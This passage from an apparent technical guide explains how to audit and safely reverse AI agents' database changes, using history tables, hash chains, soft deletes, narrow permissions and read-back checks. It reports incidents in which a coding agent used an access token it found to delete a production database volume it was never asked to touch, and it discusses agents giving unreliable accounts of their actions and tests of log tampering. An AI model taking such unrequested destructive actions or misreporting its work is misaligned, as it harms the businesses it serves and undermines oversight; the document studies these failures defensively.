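FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-12-01 10:00:00'
WHERE id = 4172;
```

If versioning was already on at that time, the query returns "active". The database stores when each version began and ended, but not who changed it. Adding an `updated_by` column solves this for updates, because each old version keeps its own value. It doesn't help with a hard delete, which ends the last version without writing a new one.

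Instead of storing only the current record, a shop with an event log stores a sequence of events, such as "customer created", "phone number changed" and "duplicate archived", and a program works out the current record by replaying them in order. To show record 4172 as it was last March, the program stops the replay at that date. Events can also distinguish between changes that leave the same data. For example, "duplicate archived" and "account closed at customer's request" both leave the status "archived". However, an event log requires a different design for most of the shop's software. Programs must be able to interpret events from years ago, and a correction typed directly into the current table disappears when the table is next rebuilt from the events.

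| Method | Earlier values | Who and why | What it cannot reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Updated by" columns | None | Last change only | Earlier changes and hard deletes |
| History table with trigger | Every change | Whatever the gateway passes on | Attempts that changed nothing, and changes made with the trigger off |
| Temporal table | Every version | Only what the row itself contains | Who made a hard delete |
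| Event log | Every event | Whatever each event includes | Changes made outside the log |

The history table is usually the best choice for a shop with a working database, because it can hold the whole stamp and the shop's existing programs can stay as they are.

### Why the agent should not write its own stamp

Suppose the agent archives record 4127 but reports that it archived 4172. A stamp written by the agent would probably also contain 4172, because the same mistake would produce both the report and the stamp. The trigger copies the row that changed, so its stamp contains 4127.

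Agent software mostly lacks this independence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the log of the run. The harness is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. It is ordinary code, so it doesn't hallucinate, but it can leave things out of the log.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the logs of 19 were missing calls the model had made. Those calls never ran, so they changed no data, but a reader could not tell from the logs that anything was missing.

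Dai and colleagues found the gap because they had kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where the harness contacted the model and acted on the computer. They then tested how well comparing the two logs exposed tampering. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered logs and none of 84 unaltered ones.

A company that keeps a history table already has such a second log for its writes. Zhao recommends comparing the two logs in both directions. If a write in the agent's log has no matching history row, it never reached the data, and if a history row under the agent's login has no matching call, the agent's log omitted that change. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies the same principle to outside services, which would record each request as they received it rather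 than as the agent described it.

A log of tool calls cannot replace the history table, even if the harness writes it perfectly. The sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) saves the time, session, function name and any error, but no data values. Logging each call's arguments helps only partly. The entry `archive_customer("Ana Ruiz")` does not show which of Ana's two records changed. A single call to delete 4127 could also remove twelve orders. The call log would then have one entry, but the history table would have thirteen rows if the orders table also has a trigger. After a timeout, the call log contains an error even though the row may have changed.

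The history table, in turn, misses writes that match no rows, because they do not run the trigger. Only the call log shows that the agent tried. A company needs both, linked by the request reference.

### What a hash chain proves

Someone with enough access could still edit the history table afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. Finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Each new entry in the chain includes the hash of the one before:

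h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is entry number i, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function.

Suppose entry 1,040 shows that the agent archived record 4127, and an employee later changes the number to 4172 to hide the mistake. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the employee replaces that hash too, entry 1,041 fails the check, because its hash depends on the old one. To avoid detection, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash.

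A person who controls the whole log can do that, probably in seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept in the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The shop can reduce this problem by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. Rewriting any entry covered by that hash then produces a mismatch with the outside party's copy.

The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and to Certificate Transparency, which used a related design across the internet.

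A hash chain cannot show that a log entry was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28. Likewise, if an agent archives record 4127 but logs "4172", the chain preserves the error.

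Missing entries are just as hard to detect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for agents but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. Zhao proves that this limit is unavoidable when the agent or its operator is the log's only writer. If an agent takes one unauthorized action in March and the operator leaves it out, the log has the same entries and valid hashes as it would if the agent had taken only the authorized actions. No examination of that log can distinguish the two cases.

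### How far to trust the stated reason

The stated reason is the least reliable field in the stamp. Like the Replit agent's explanation of the deletion, it is generated text that may not describe what led to the call. For example, the agent may have archived 4172 because it came last in the search results, whatever reason it gave. Asking for the reason as part of the call, before the write, prevents the agent from fitting it to a known outcome but doesn't establish the cause.

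Readers of logs tend to give an agent's own words too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to examine logs, quote their evidence, and label which quotations rested on something other than the agent's statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled about 96% of its quotations this way, but the true figure was 41%. The other two models overestimated their shares by 18 and 46 percentage points.

The reason is still worth storing because it can contain claims that staff or software can check. If the agent archives 4127 and gives "has no orders" as its reason, a check of the record will find its twelve orders and reveal the mistake. The stamp should label the reason as the agent's statement and keep it separate from the request reference, which shows what the owner asked for.

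### Legal duties and draft standards

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required drug companies and others it regulates to keep audit trails for electronic records. The rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e) in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, computer-generated trails that "independently record the date and time" when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

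"Updated by" columns don't satisfy this rule because they lose the earlier values. A history table fits much better if nobody can edit it. The rule was written for human operators and doesn't mention model versions or stated reasons. Zwetkow (2015), in *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, adds that each entry must identify the individual who entered the data and, where regulations require it, include the reason for a change.

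Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

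An agent that tidies a shop's customer list is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably is. Zhao points out that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A January 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, gives the minimum retention period for the Act's logs as six months. The shop might take longer than that to discover that a customer was wrongly archived.

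More detailed standards are still being written. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group has since adopted under a new name, lists seven things that an audit log must contain. The list in the July text (IETF, 2026) includes the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the action requested and whether the system allowed it, and the time with a reference number. The other items cover risk assessments and withdrawn permissions.

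The list omits old and new values. Zhao notes that it also omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a security organisation, recommends logging those details in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

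NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October 2026. They call for a distinct identity for each agent and a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten, and plans a practical guide with worked examples. Tamper evidence does not protect against an entry that was false when first written, so Zhao proposes that standards also require a named second writer for every type of consequential action.

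### Cost, personal data and unread logs

Storage is seldom a good reason to omit stamps. If a stamp with two copies of the row takes 1.5 kilobytes and agents make 10,000 writes a day, the history table grows by about 5.5 gigabytes a year. Recording the stamp should also add little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, has a design target of under a millisecond per event.

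Proving to a regulator that the system works can cost far more. The FDA reported concerns that some readings of its electronic-records rules, including those on audit trails, would greatly increase compliance costs and discourage innovation. It responded by interpreting the rules narrowly and using discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. An organization can limit the expense by stamping only writes, which made up less than a fifth of agents' steps in Cuadron and colleagues' customer-service tests.

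The privacy objection is stronger. When Ana changes her phone number, the old number stays in the history table, where an employee without access to the customer table might be able to read it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive content, limiting how long the company keeps it, or storing only a summary. But the company can't restore the old number from a redacted stamp that reads only "phone number changed".

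Deleting a value from an entry in a hash chain breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing personal values in a separate table and including only their hashes in the chain. The chain then still passes its check after the shop deletes a value, for instance when a customer exercises the legal right to erasure. Each hash should also cover a random string that the shop deletes with the value. Otherwise someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

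An audit trail prevents nothing unless someone reads it, though it can still help after an incident. Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, says many companies treat the FDA's rule as a checkbox. Telling staff to read more would achieve little, because people miss many alterations. Dai and colleagues had three people read each log, and the majority verdict identified only 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The best model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs.

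Software can do much of this reading by looking for specific problems. The shop could run this query every night to find customers that an agent archived even though they have orders:

```sql
SELECT h.record_id, h.agent, h.request_ref
FROM customer_history h
WHERE h.agent IS NOT NULL
  AND h.new_row->>'status' = 'archived'
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o
              WHERE o.customer_id = h.record_id);
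```

If the agent had archived 4127 by mistake, the owner would find that record in the results the next morning. Correctly archiving 4172 would not produce a result, because that record has no orders. Another query could list change requests that have no history row, which would show if the agent had never archived the duplicate.

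## Why mark a record as deleted instead of deleting it?

If a nightly query shows that the agent archived the wrong customer, the owner can repair the mistake only if the customer's data still exist. A soft delete keeps the data for a fixed restore period. To support this, the shop adds two dates to its customer table, and the agent's write for record 4172 becomes:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET status = 'archived',
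    archived_at = now(),
    purge_after = now() + interval '30 days',
    version = 3
WHERE id = 4172 AND status = 'active' AND version = 2;
```

The agent supplies only the record number and the version it last read. The shop's tool fills in the rest of the command, including the purge date. Ana's name and new phone number stay in the row, and the history table receives the usual audit stamp. The record disappears from ordinary searches because the shop's programs read a view, a stored query that works like a table, and this view contains only active customers. The shop allows three changes of status:

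| Change | Before | After | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Active | Archived | Agent or staff | Any time |
| Restore | Archived | Active | Staff | Before the purge date |
| Purge | Archived | No row | A separate program | After the purge date |

A restored record gets version 4 instead of going back to 2, so version checks still work. The restore should also bring back the status the record had before deletion. Pipe17's *Deleted Orders*, a help page for order-management software, warns that a restored order returns as "New", whatever its status was. If staff overlook this, the warehouse could ship an order twice.

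The purge runs under its own login and hard-deletes archived rows whose purge date has passed. The agent cannot shorten the restore period, because its login has no permission to delete rows and its tool does not let it choose the purge date. Outschool's *deleting data without regrets* recommends giving the purge login, too, as few permissions as possible, since a mistake in a scheduled deletion does more damage when the login has access to more data.

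Google's *Soft delete*, a design rule for the company's programming interfaces, follows a similar pattern. Lists leave out a deleted item, but a request for that exact item still returns it, along with its deletion and purge times. Permanently deleting an item before its purge date requires a separate command with its own permission. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common restore periods. According to the chapter, there is little reason to go beyond 60 days, because people notice most hijacked accounts and data problems within that time.

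### "Deleted" or "merged into 4127"

A deletion flag hides a record without showing what happened to it. In *Don't Delete, Just Don't*, Dahan (2009) objected that programmers argued about such flags without asking what the business was doing. He later advised a reader to avoid deleting a record once other people's data refer to it, and to look for a more meaningful change of status.

Shopify's *orderDelete* command permanently removes an order, but it works only on certain types of order. Staff cancel the others. According to Shopify's *Canceling orders*, a cancellation involves a reason and a refund, with options to restock the goods and notify the customer. If an agent only set a deletion flag on a paid order, the order would disappear from the list but the customer would get no refund.

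For Ana's duplicate, the shop can keep the status "archived" and add a column called `merged_into`, which holds the number 4127. A shop assistant who opens an old link to 4172 then finds the right record. The column also allows a simple check:

`ALTER TABLE customers ADD CHECK (merged_into <> id);`

If the agent transposes two digits and tries to merge record 4127 into itself, the database rejects the write with an error. This check would not catch the mistake if the agent swapped the two record numbers and merged 4127 into 4172.

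In *Modeling discussions*, Ayende argues against software that accepts an ordinary delete command and silently turns it into a change of status, because this confuses people about what the system is doing. Although the conversion may seem convenient, it would confuse an agent too. The agent could tell a customer that the shop had permanently erased their data when the row was still there.

### A database in which the agent cannot delete

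Microsoft's *Enable Soft Delete in Azure SQL* (2026) sets out a design for databases that AI agents use. Its example is a to-do list. With the shop's customers in its place, the main steps look like this:

```sql
CREATE PROCEDURE dbo.DeleteCustomer @Id INT AS
  UPDATE dbo.Customers SET IsDeleted = 1 WHERE Id = @Id;
GO
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON dbo.Customers TO ShopAgent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON dbo.DeleteCustomer TO ShopAgent;
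GO
CREATE FUNCTION dbo.fn_Visible(@IsDeleted BIT)
RETURNS TABLE WITH SCHEMABINDING AS RETURN
  SELECT 1 AS ok
  WHERE @IsDeleted = 0
     OR DATABASE_PRINCIPAL_ID() <> DATABASE_PRINCIPAL_ID('ShopAgent');
GO
CREATE SECURITY POLICY dbo.CustomerFilter
ADD FILTER PREDICATE dbo.fn_Visible(IsDeleted)
ON dbo.Customers WITH (STATE = ON);
```

The first command creates a stored procedure, a small program inside the database, that marks one customer as deleted. The `GRANT` lines let the agent's login read, add and update customers and run the procedure. They do not include `DELETE`, so the database rejects any `DELETE FROM Customers` statement the agent sends.

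The rest sets up row-level security, a rule that the database applies to every row before it runs a command. When the agent is logged in, its queries skip rows marked as deleted. The agent cannot leave out this filter, because the database applies it automatically. Queries from every other login still include those rows, so the shop's own programs need their own view or policy to hide them.

Microsoft calls the procedure the application's only way to delete, but the login is also allowed to update the table directly. An agent that sent `UPDATE Customers SET IsDeleted = 1` with no `WHERE` clause would hide every customer at once. It could also overwrite every phone number, and a soft delete does not preserve overwritten values. The shop can close most of this gap by granting update permission only on the columns the agent needs, as in `GRANT UPDATE (Name, Phone)`. The procedure would still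 work, because SQL Server does not check table permissions again when the procedure and the table have the same owner.

### Should the agent be able to restore a record?

If the agent archives customer 4127 under this design, then notices the twelve orders and tries to set `IsDeleted` back to 0, the update matches nothing because the filter has already hidden the row. The agent could easily misread that result as proof that the customer never existed.

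Microsoft suggests an extra rule for anyone who wants an explicit refusal when an agent tries to restore a deleted row, but the rule would probably block deletions instead. It checks a row's new values after an update. A restore never reaches that check because the filter hides the row first, but the delete procedure sets `IsDeleted` to 1 under the agent's login, which the rule forbids. A shop should test this before relying on the rule. A tool that returns "customer 4127 is archived; ask staff to restore it" is more dependable.

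A shop has good reasons to let only people restore records. An agent that has just confused two records is a poor judge of which one to restore. If it could restore any record, it might also bring back the data of a customer who had asked the shop to erase it. And when a person has to restore the record, someone at the shop learns about the mistake.

The drawback is that staff cannot find the customer with twelve orders until someone with the right permission restores the record. To avoid this delay, a shop that archives hundreds of records a day could give the agent a second procedure that restores only records archived in the same session within the last few minutes. For a small shop, asking the owner is probably enough.

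### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its database sat on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, recounts that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

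Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, according to Crane, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway's programming interface (API). The token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the volume at once. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the company would have kept it for 48 hours and let them undo the deletion.

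Crane believed the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no bookings for, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

The backups had survived, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site for every customer. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then PocketOS had been working from the old copy for about two days.

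Some accounts still describe a permanent loss. According to the subheading of Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider wiped the backups, although the article itself mentions the recovery. An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss". The outage and the emergency work made the incident serious, but both companies confirmed that the data was recovered.

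Railway's API had no soft delete for the agent to bypass, and any script that sent the same command would have had the same result. Accounts of the incident also commonly say that the agent got around a soft delete. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) uses the word "bypassed", and Abdelwahab writes that the agent "skipped past" Railway's protections.

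Railway's staff knew this before the incident. On 13 April, eleven days before the agent deleted PocketOS's volume, a customer asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had tried to remove one of two conflicting volumes with `volumeDelete` but chose the one with live data. Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

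### Every path to the data

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now worked this way, but later forum threads suggest that some did not.

In May, a customer lost live data by replacing a volume. The reply in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*, explained that deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period but wiping it does not. In June, whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, described deleting a whole project from the command line while clearing out empty duplicates. Support answered that command-line and API deletions were still immediate and permanent. Either Railway handled project deletions differently from volume deletions, or the support reply described the old rules. The thread closed without showing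 whether Railway recovered the data.

By July, volumes deleted from the command line remained for 48 hours, but some customers did not understand what they were seeing. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a customer who tried to rescue a volume by attaching it to a running service. Only a link that Railway emails to administrators could restore it, and the customer lost the data, which fortunately came from a development system.

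The following month, alfer-svg (2026) reported the opposite problem in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*. The customer tried to delete a volume through the API, the dashboard and the command line. Each reported success, but the volume stayed on the list, so the customer asked Railway to remove it by force. One of the attempts had worked, and the volume was still listed because its 48-hour deletion delay had not ended. An agent in the same position might try increasingly drastic commands. Google's design rule reduces this risk by having the delete command return the item with its new status and purge date instead of an empty reply.

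Someone could delete a shop's customer records through the agent's login, the admin page, an import script, the `TRUNCATE` command or the purge program itself. Google found that its worst sudden deletions came from developers who were new to a piece of code and were changing how it deleted data. It therefore recommends building soft deletion into the storage system, where new code cannot easily bypass it. Google also describes a second delay, called lazy deletion, in which the storage provider keeps data for up to a few weeks after an application deletes it.

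In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge* disappeared from the production company's server, and the Swedish broadcaster TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it. TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats the role of AI as disputed. The backup failed, so editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived. Keeping deleted files on the server for a restore period could have saved the edit, whether a person or an AI agent deleted it.

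### Why a rule in the prompt is not a limit

PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a hosting company. As Crane put it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," so even a perfectly worded rule would only have made the deletion less likely.

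A permission works differently, because the system that holds the data checks it on every request. If the token had covered only the staging environment, Railway would have refused to delete a live volume, whatever the agent had concluded about its task. Crane complained that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replied that tokens for a single project or environment did exist, but admitted that the page for creating them did not make the choice clear.

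Both are partly right. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but Abdelwahab describes limits on individual actions only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf. A token for managing the live system's domains could still have deleted that system's database. Microsoft's design restricts the action, since the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete any record in the table.

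Written rules are still useful for matters of judgement, such as which of two customer records is the duplicate. Permissions can't prevent a mistake there, because the agent needs the right to archive customers to do its job. A soft delete limits the damage when an action is permitted but wrong.

### The case against soft deletes

Many experienced programmers dislike soft deletes. In his 2022 essay *soft deletion*, the engineer Brandur Leach first objects that every query has to filter out deleted rows, and a programmer who forgets this once may show people data that should be gone. Some software adds the filter automatically, as SuperOffice's *soft delete* describes for a customer-records system, but Leach argues that people who then query the database directly are even more likely to forget it. An agent that writes its own SQL would have the same problem, although row-level security largely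 solves it.

Foreign keys are a harder problem. A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another, for example that every order must belong to an existing customer. If the agent tries to hard-delete customer 4127, a foreign key in its usual form blocks the command because of the twelve orders. A soft delete goes through, since the customer's row still exists. In this respect the safer command removes a protection, and the agent's mistake passes without an error. Ayende, in *Avoid Soft Deletes*, warns that references to hidden rows can leave data that are corrupt for all practical purposes. The shop can restore the protection by adding a condition to the archive command:

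`AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders WHERE customer_id = customers.id)`

The agent can then archive 4172 but not 4127, and staff handle customers with orders themselves.

Soft deletes also complicate rules that require unique values. If no two customers may have the same email address and the rule counts deleted records, the shop cannot add Ana's address to record 4127 while it is still on deleted record 4172. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* points out that the rule therefore has to ignore deleted records, and that a restored record may then clash with a newer one. Once 4127 has the address, the shop cannot restore 4172 without changing the address on one of them.

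The storage cost of soft deletes depends mainly on how much data a company deletes, according to Google Cloud. The extra space needed is roughly the amount deleted per day multiplied by the restore period in days. A shop that archives 50 customer records of 1.5 kilobytes a day and keeps them for 30 days needs about 2 megabytes. A service that discards a terabyte of temporary files a day would need 30 terabytes for the same period.

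Leach's strongest objection is that deleted records are hardly ever restored. In more than ten years at three companies, including the hosting company Heroku and the payments company Stripe, Leach knew of no one who had restored one. A former Stripe colleague later wrote that it had happened there, but rarely. When important Heroku customers deleted an app by accident, the staff decided against restoring it. The deletion had also changed other systems, and the staff didn't want to try reversing those changes for the first time during an emergency. Instead, they built a new app and copied the old data into it.

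Leach prefers to hard-delete the row and keep a copy in a separate table. In a follow-up, *deleted record insert*, Leach describes a trigger that makes the copy automatically and reports no problems after several months. The shop's history table already does this, because its trigger saves the old row on every delete. With hard deletes, ordinary queries need no filter to exclude deleted rows, and foreign keys work normally. But someone has to rebuild a lost record by hand, and the agent's login needs permission to delete.

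Google, by contrast, calls soft deletion the first of three layers of protection, ahead of backups and regular checks of the data. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the most common losses that users noticed came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. Google believes that without soft deletion, it could not have kept up with helping people who had deleted something by accident. An edit history is a poor substitute because some systems erase an item's history along with the item.

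The two accounts disagree mostly about where to keep deleted data and how easy it should be to restore. Leach also keeps the data, and staff at the three companies did consult deleted records when answering support requests or tracing bugs. Google runs services such as Gmail, where huge numbers of people delete things by mistake and a message is easy to put back. At Heroku, a deletion shut down servers and changed other companies' systems. A customer record in a shop is closer to the Gmail case, as long as archiving it does not trigger refunds or emails.

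An easy restore matters more with agents, because they can make many wrong changes before anyone notices. But Heroku's example suggests that a restore nobody has tried may be useless in an emergency, so the shop should occasionally archive a test customer and restore it.

### The right to erasure

Keeping deleted data can also break the law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in many cases. The company normally has a month to act on the request. A soft delete alone does not satisfy the law, because the row still holds the person's name and phone number.

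A timed purge solves most of this problem because it keeps the data long enough to correct a mistake, then deletes them. But if Ana asks for erasure on 1 December and the agent archives the record on 5 December, a 30-day restore period ends on 4 January, after the deadline. For erasure requests, the shop should count the restore period from the day of the request and shorten it, perhaps to 14 days.

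Here too, the agent should not be able to set the purge date, or it could turn any soft delete into an almost immediate hard delete. A staff member can confirm the request, and the purge program can then apply the shorter period.

Customers with orders need different treatment. The GDPR lets a company keep data that another law requires it to keep, and tax law often requires a record of sales. A purge can also fail when other tables refer to the row. Leach's purge command had to cover 30 tables, and forgetting to add one could make the command fail a year later. For customer 4127, the purge program could erase the contact details that no law requires the shop to keep, but leave the numbered row so that the twelve orders still have a customer.

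Dahan suggested in 2012 that scrambling personal data would often be enough to comply with privacy laws. Under the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, that works only if nobody can reverse the scrambling or link the result back to the person.

The purge also has to remove copies of Ana's data. The history table holds her old phone number, and Leach's table of deleted records would too. Backups are harder to edit, so companies usually let them expire on a schedule. If the shop restores a backup from before the purge, Ana's data will come back with it, so the shop needs a list of purged record numbers, without names, to repeat the deletions.

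## How can an agent check that its change took effect?

Audit stamps and soft deletes help people find and reverse a mistake after the agent has finished, while a read-back can reveal it when the agent is still working. The full check for Ana's duplicate, record 4172, takes five steps.

### Five steps for one record

The agent starts by reading both records, since the name alone cannot show which one is the duplicate:

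```sql
SELECT c.id, c.phone, c.status, c.version,
       (SELECT count(*) FROM orders o
        WHERE o.customer_id = c.id) AS orders
FROM customers c
WHERE c.name = 'Ana Ruiz';
```

The result lists record 4127 with 12 orders at version 7, and record 4172 with no orders at version 2. The agent chooses 4172, and the shop's tool keeps the result for later comparison.

The agent then archives the record with a command that ends with `WHERE id = 4172 AND status = 'active' AND version = 2`. The database tests these conditions and makes the change in one operation, so nobody can alter the record in between. If the version no longer matches, the agent should read both records again before deciding whether to retry with the new version number, because a shop assistant may have just attached a new order to 4172.

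The tool then checks how many rows changed and treats any number other than one as an error. If more than one row changed, the condition was too broad, and the tool can cancel the write if it opened a transaction and has not yet committed it.

After the commit, the tool reads record 4172 again. It should look up the record by number in the customer table rather than in the view that staff use. That view hides archived records, so it would return nothing whether the agent had archived the record or hard-deleted it. The read should also go to the main copy of the database, since other copies may lag behind.

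Finally, the tool tests a postcondition: record 4172 has the status "archived", record 4127 is still active with 12 orders, and exactly one row changed. As a query, it looks like this:

```sql
SELECT
  EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM customers
          WHERE id = 4172 AND status = 'archived' AND version = 3)
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM customers
              WHERE id = 4127 AND status = 'active')
  AND (SELECT count(*) FROM orders
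       WHERE customer_id = 4127) = 12
  AND (SELECT count(*) FROM customer_history
       WHERE request_ref = 'r-5531') = 1
  AS passed;
```

The last condition counts the audit stamps that carry the owner's request number. The gateway has to run this query because the agent's login can't access the history table.

The test can raise a false alarm if Ana places a thirteenth order while the agent is working, because the count will be off even though the agent made no mistake. A busy shop could instead save the twelve order numbers at the start and check that those orders all still belong to 4127.

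### Why the test covers more than record 4172

Each part of the postcondition catches mistakes that the others miss.

| What the agent did | 4172 archived? | 4127 active with 12 orders? | One row changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived 4172 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archived 4127 by mistake | No | No | Yes |
| Archived both records | Yes | No | No |
| Archived 4172 and an unrelated customer | Yes | Yes | No |
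| Hard-deleted 4172 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed nothing | No | Yes | No |

A test of record 4172 alone would pass even if the agent had archived every customer. Counting the new rows in the history table would catch this, and it also shows mistakes that the agent has already reversed. If the agent archives 4127, notices the orders, restores the record and then archives 4172, the final data look right, but the history table has three new rows instead of one.

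The count covers only tables that have a history trigger. If the archive tool also emails Ana, the test must separately check that the mail service sent exactly one email.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues define a postcondition as a function C(S′) of the data after the write, which equals 1 if the data fully and correctly show every expected effect and 0 otherwise. Their condition for an invoice requires the row to exist with the right invoice number and amount, because a partial write can create a row with fields missing. Their condition for activating a customer tests the status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, although the task allows only one.

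### Checking the target before the write

An agent that reads back its change discovers a wrong target only after changing it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied how to prevent writes to the wrong target. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, and expressed each edit in several formats. Some formats gave a location, such as a range of line numbers or a function name, and others quoted the text to be replaced. Althoubi then altered the files slightly, as a colleague's edit might, and applied the edits.

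When the text had moved by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without reporting an error. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even in files that nobody had altered. Edits that quoted the exact text never silently changed the wrong place if the software rejected the edit when the text appeared twice, but 2% did if it used the first match.

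Exact matching was safe, but it applied only 17.6% of the edits to altered files and rejected the rest. A looser method that tolerated small differences applied 97.7% correctly and put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. Althoubi also built a tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only about half of the single edits to altered files.

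Record numbers do not shift as line numbers do, so a shop's error rate should be far below 99%. But like a line number, "4172" contains nothing the agent can compare with the intended customer. Names can also be ambiguous, because two customers may both be called Ana Ruiz, just as two functions may share a name.

The version check helps by accident. If the agent transposes two digits and sends 4127 with version 2, the write fails, because 4127 is at version 7. In a real shop, however, hundreds of customers could be at version 2. A more reliable method is to add a detail that only the right record contains, such as Ana's new phone number:

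`AND phone = '555-0142'`

If the record number and the phone number belong to different records, the command changes no rows and the tool returns an error. Althoubi suggests a related check for databases, in which software tests a prepared write against a constraint before committing it, but the experiments did not include one. No check of this kind can detect that the agent has chosen the wrong record, because an agent that mistakes record 4127 for the duplicate will also quote that record's phone number, and the two will match.

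### When the response does not arrive

If the network stalls during the write, the tool receives a timeout instead of a row count. A read-back can often show whether the write took effect, but some systems take seconds or minutes to show a new value. A search index or sent-mail folder may lag like this. For this reason, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let their check return one of three verdicts.

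| Verdict | What the check found | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| True | The stored data pass the postcondition | Report success and do not repeat the write |
| False | An up-to-date read shows that the data do not pass | Repeat the write if the change is simply absent |
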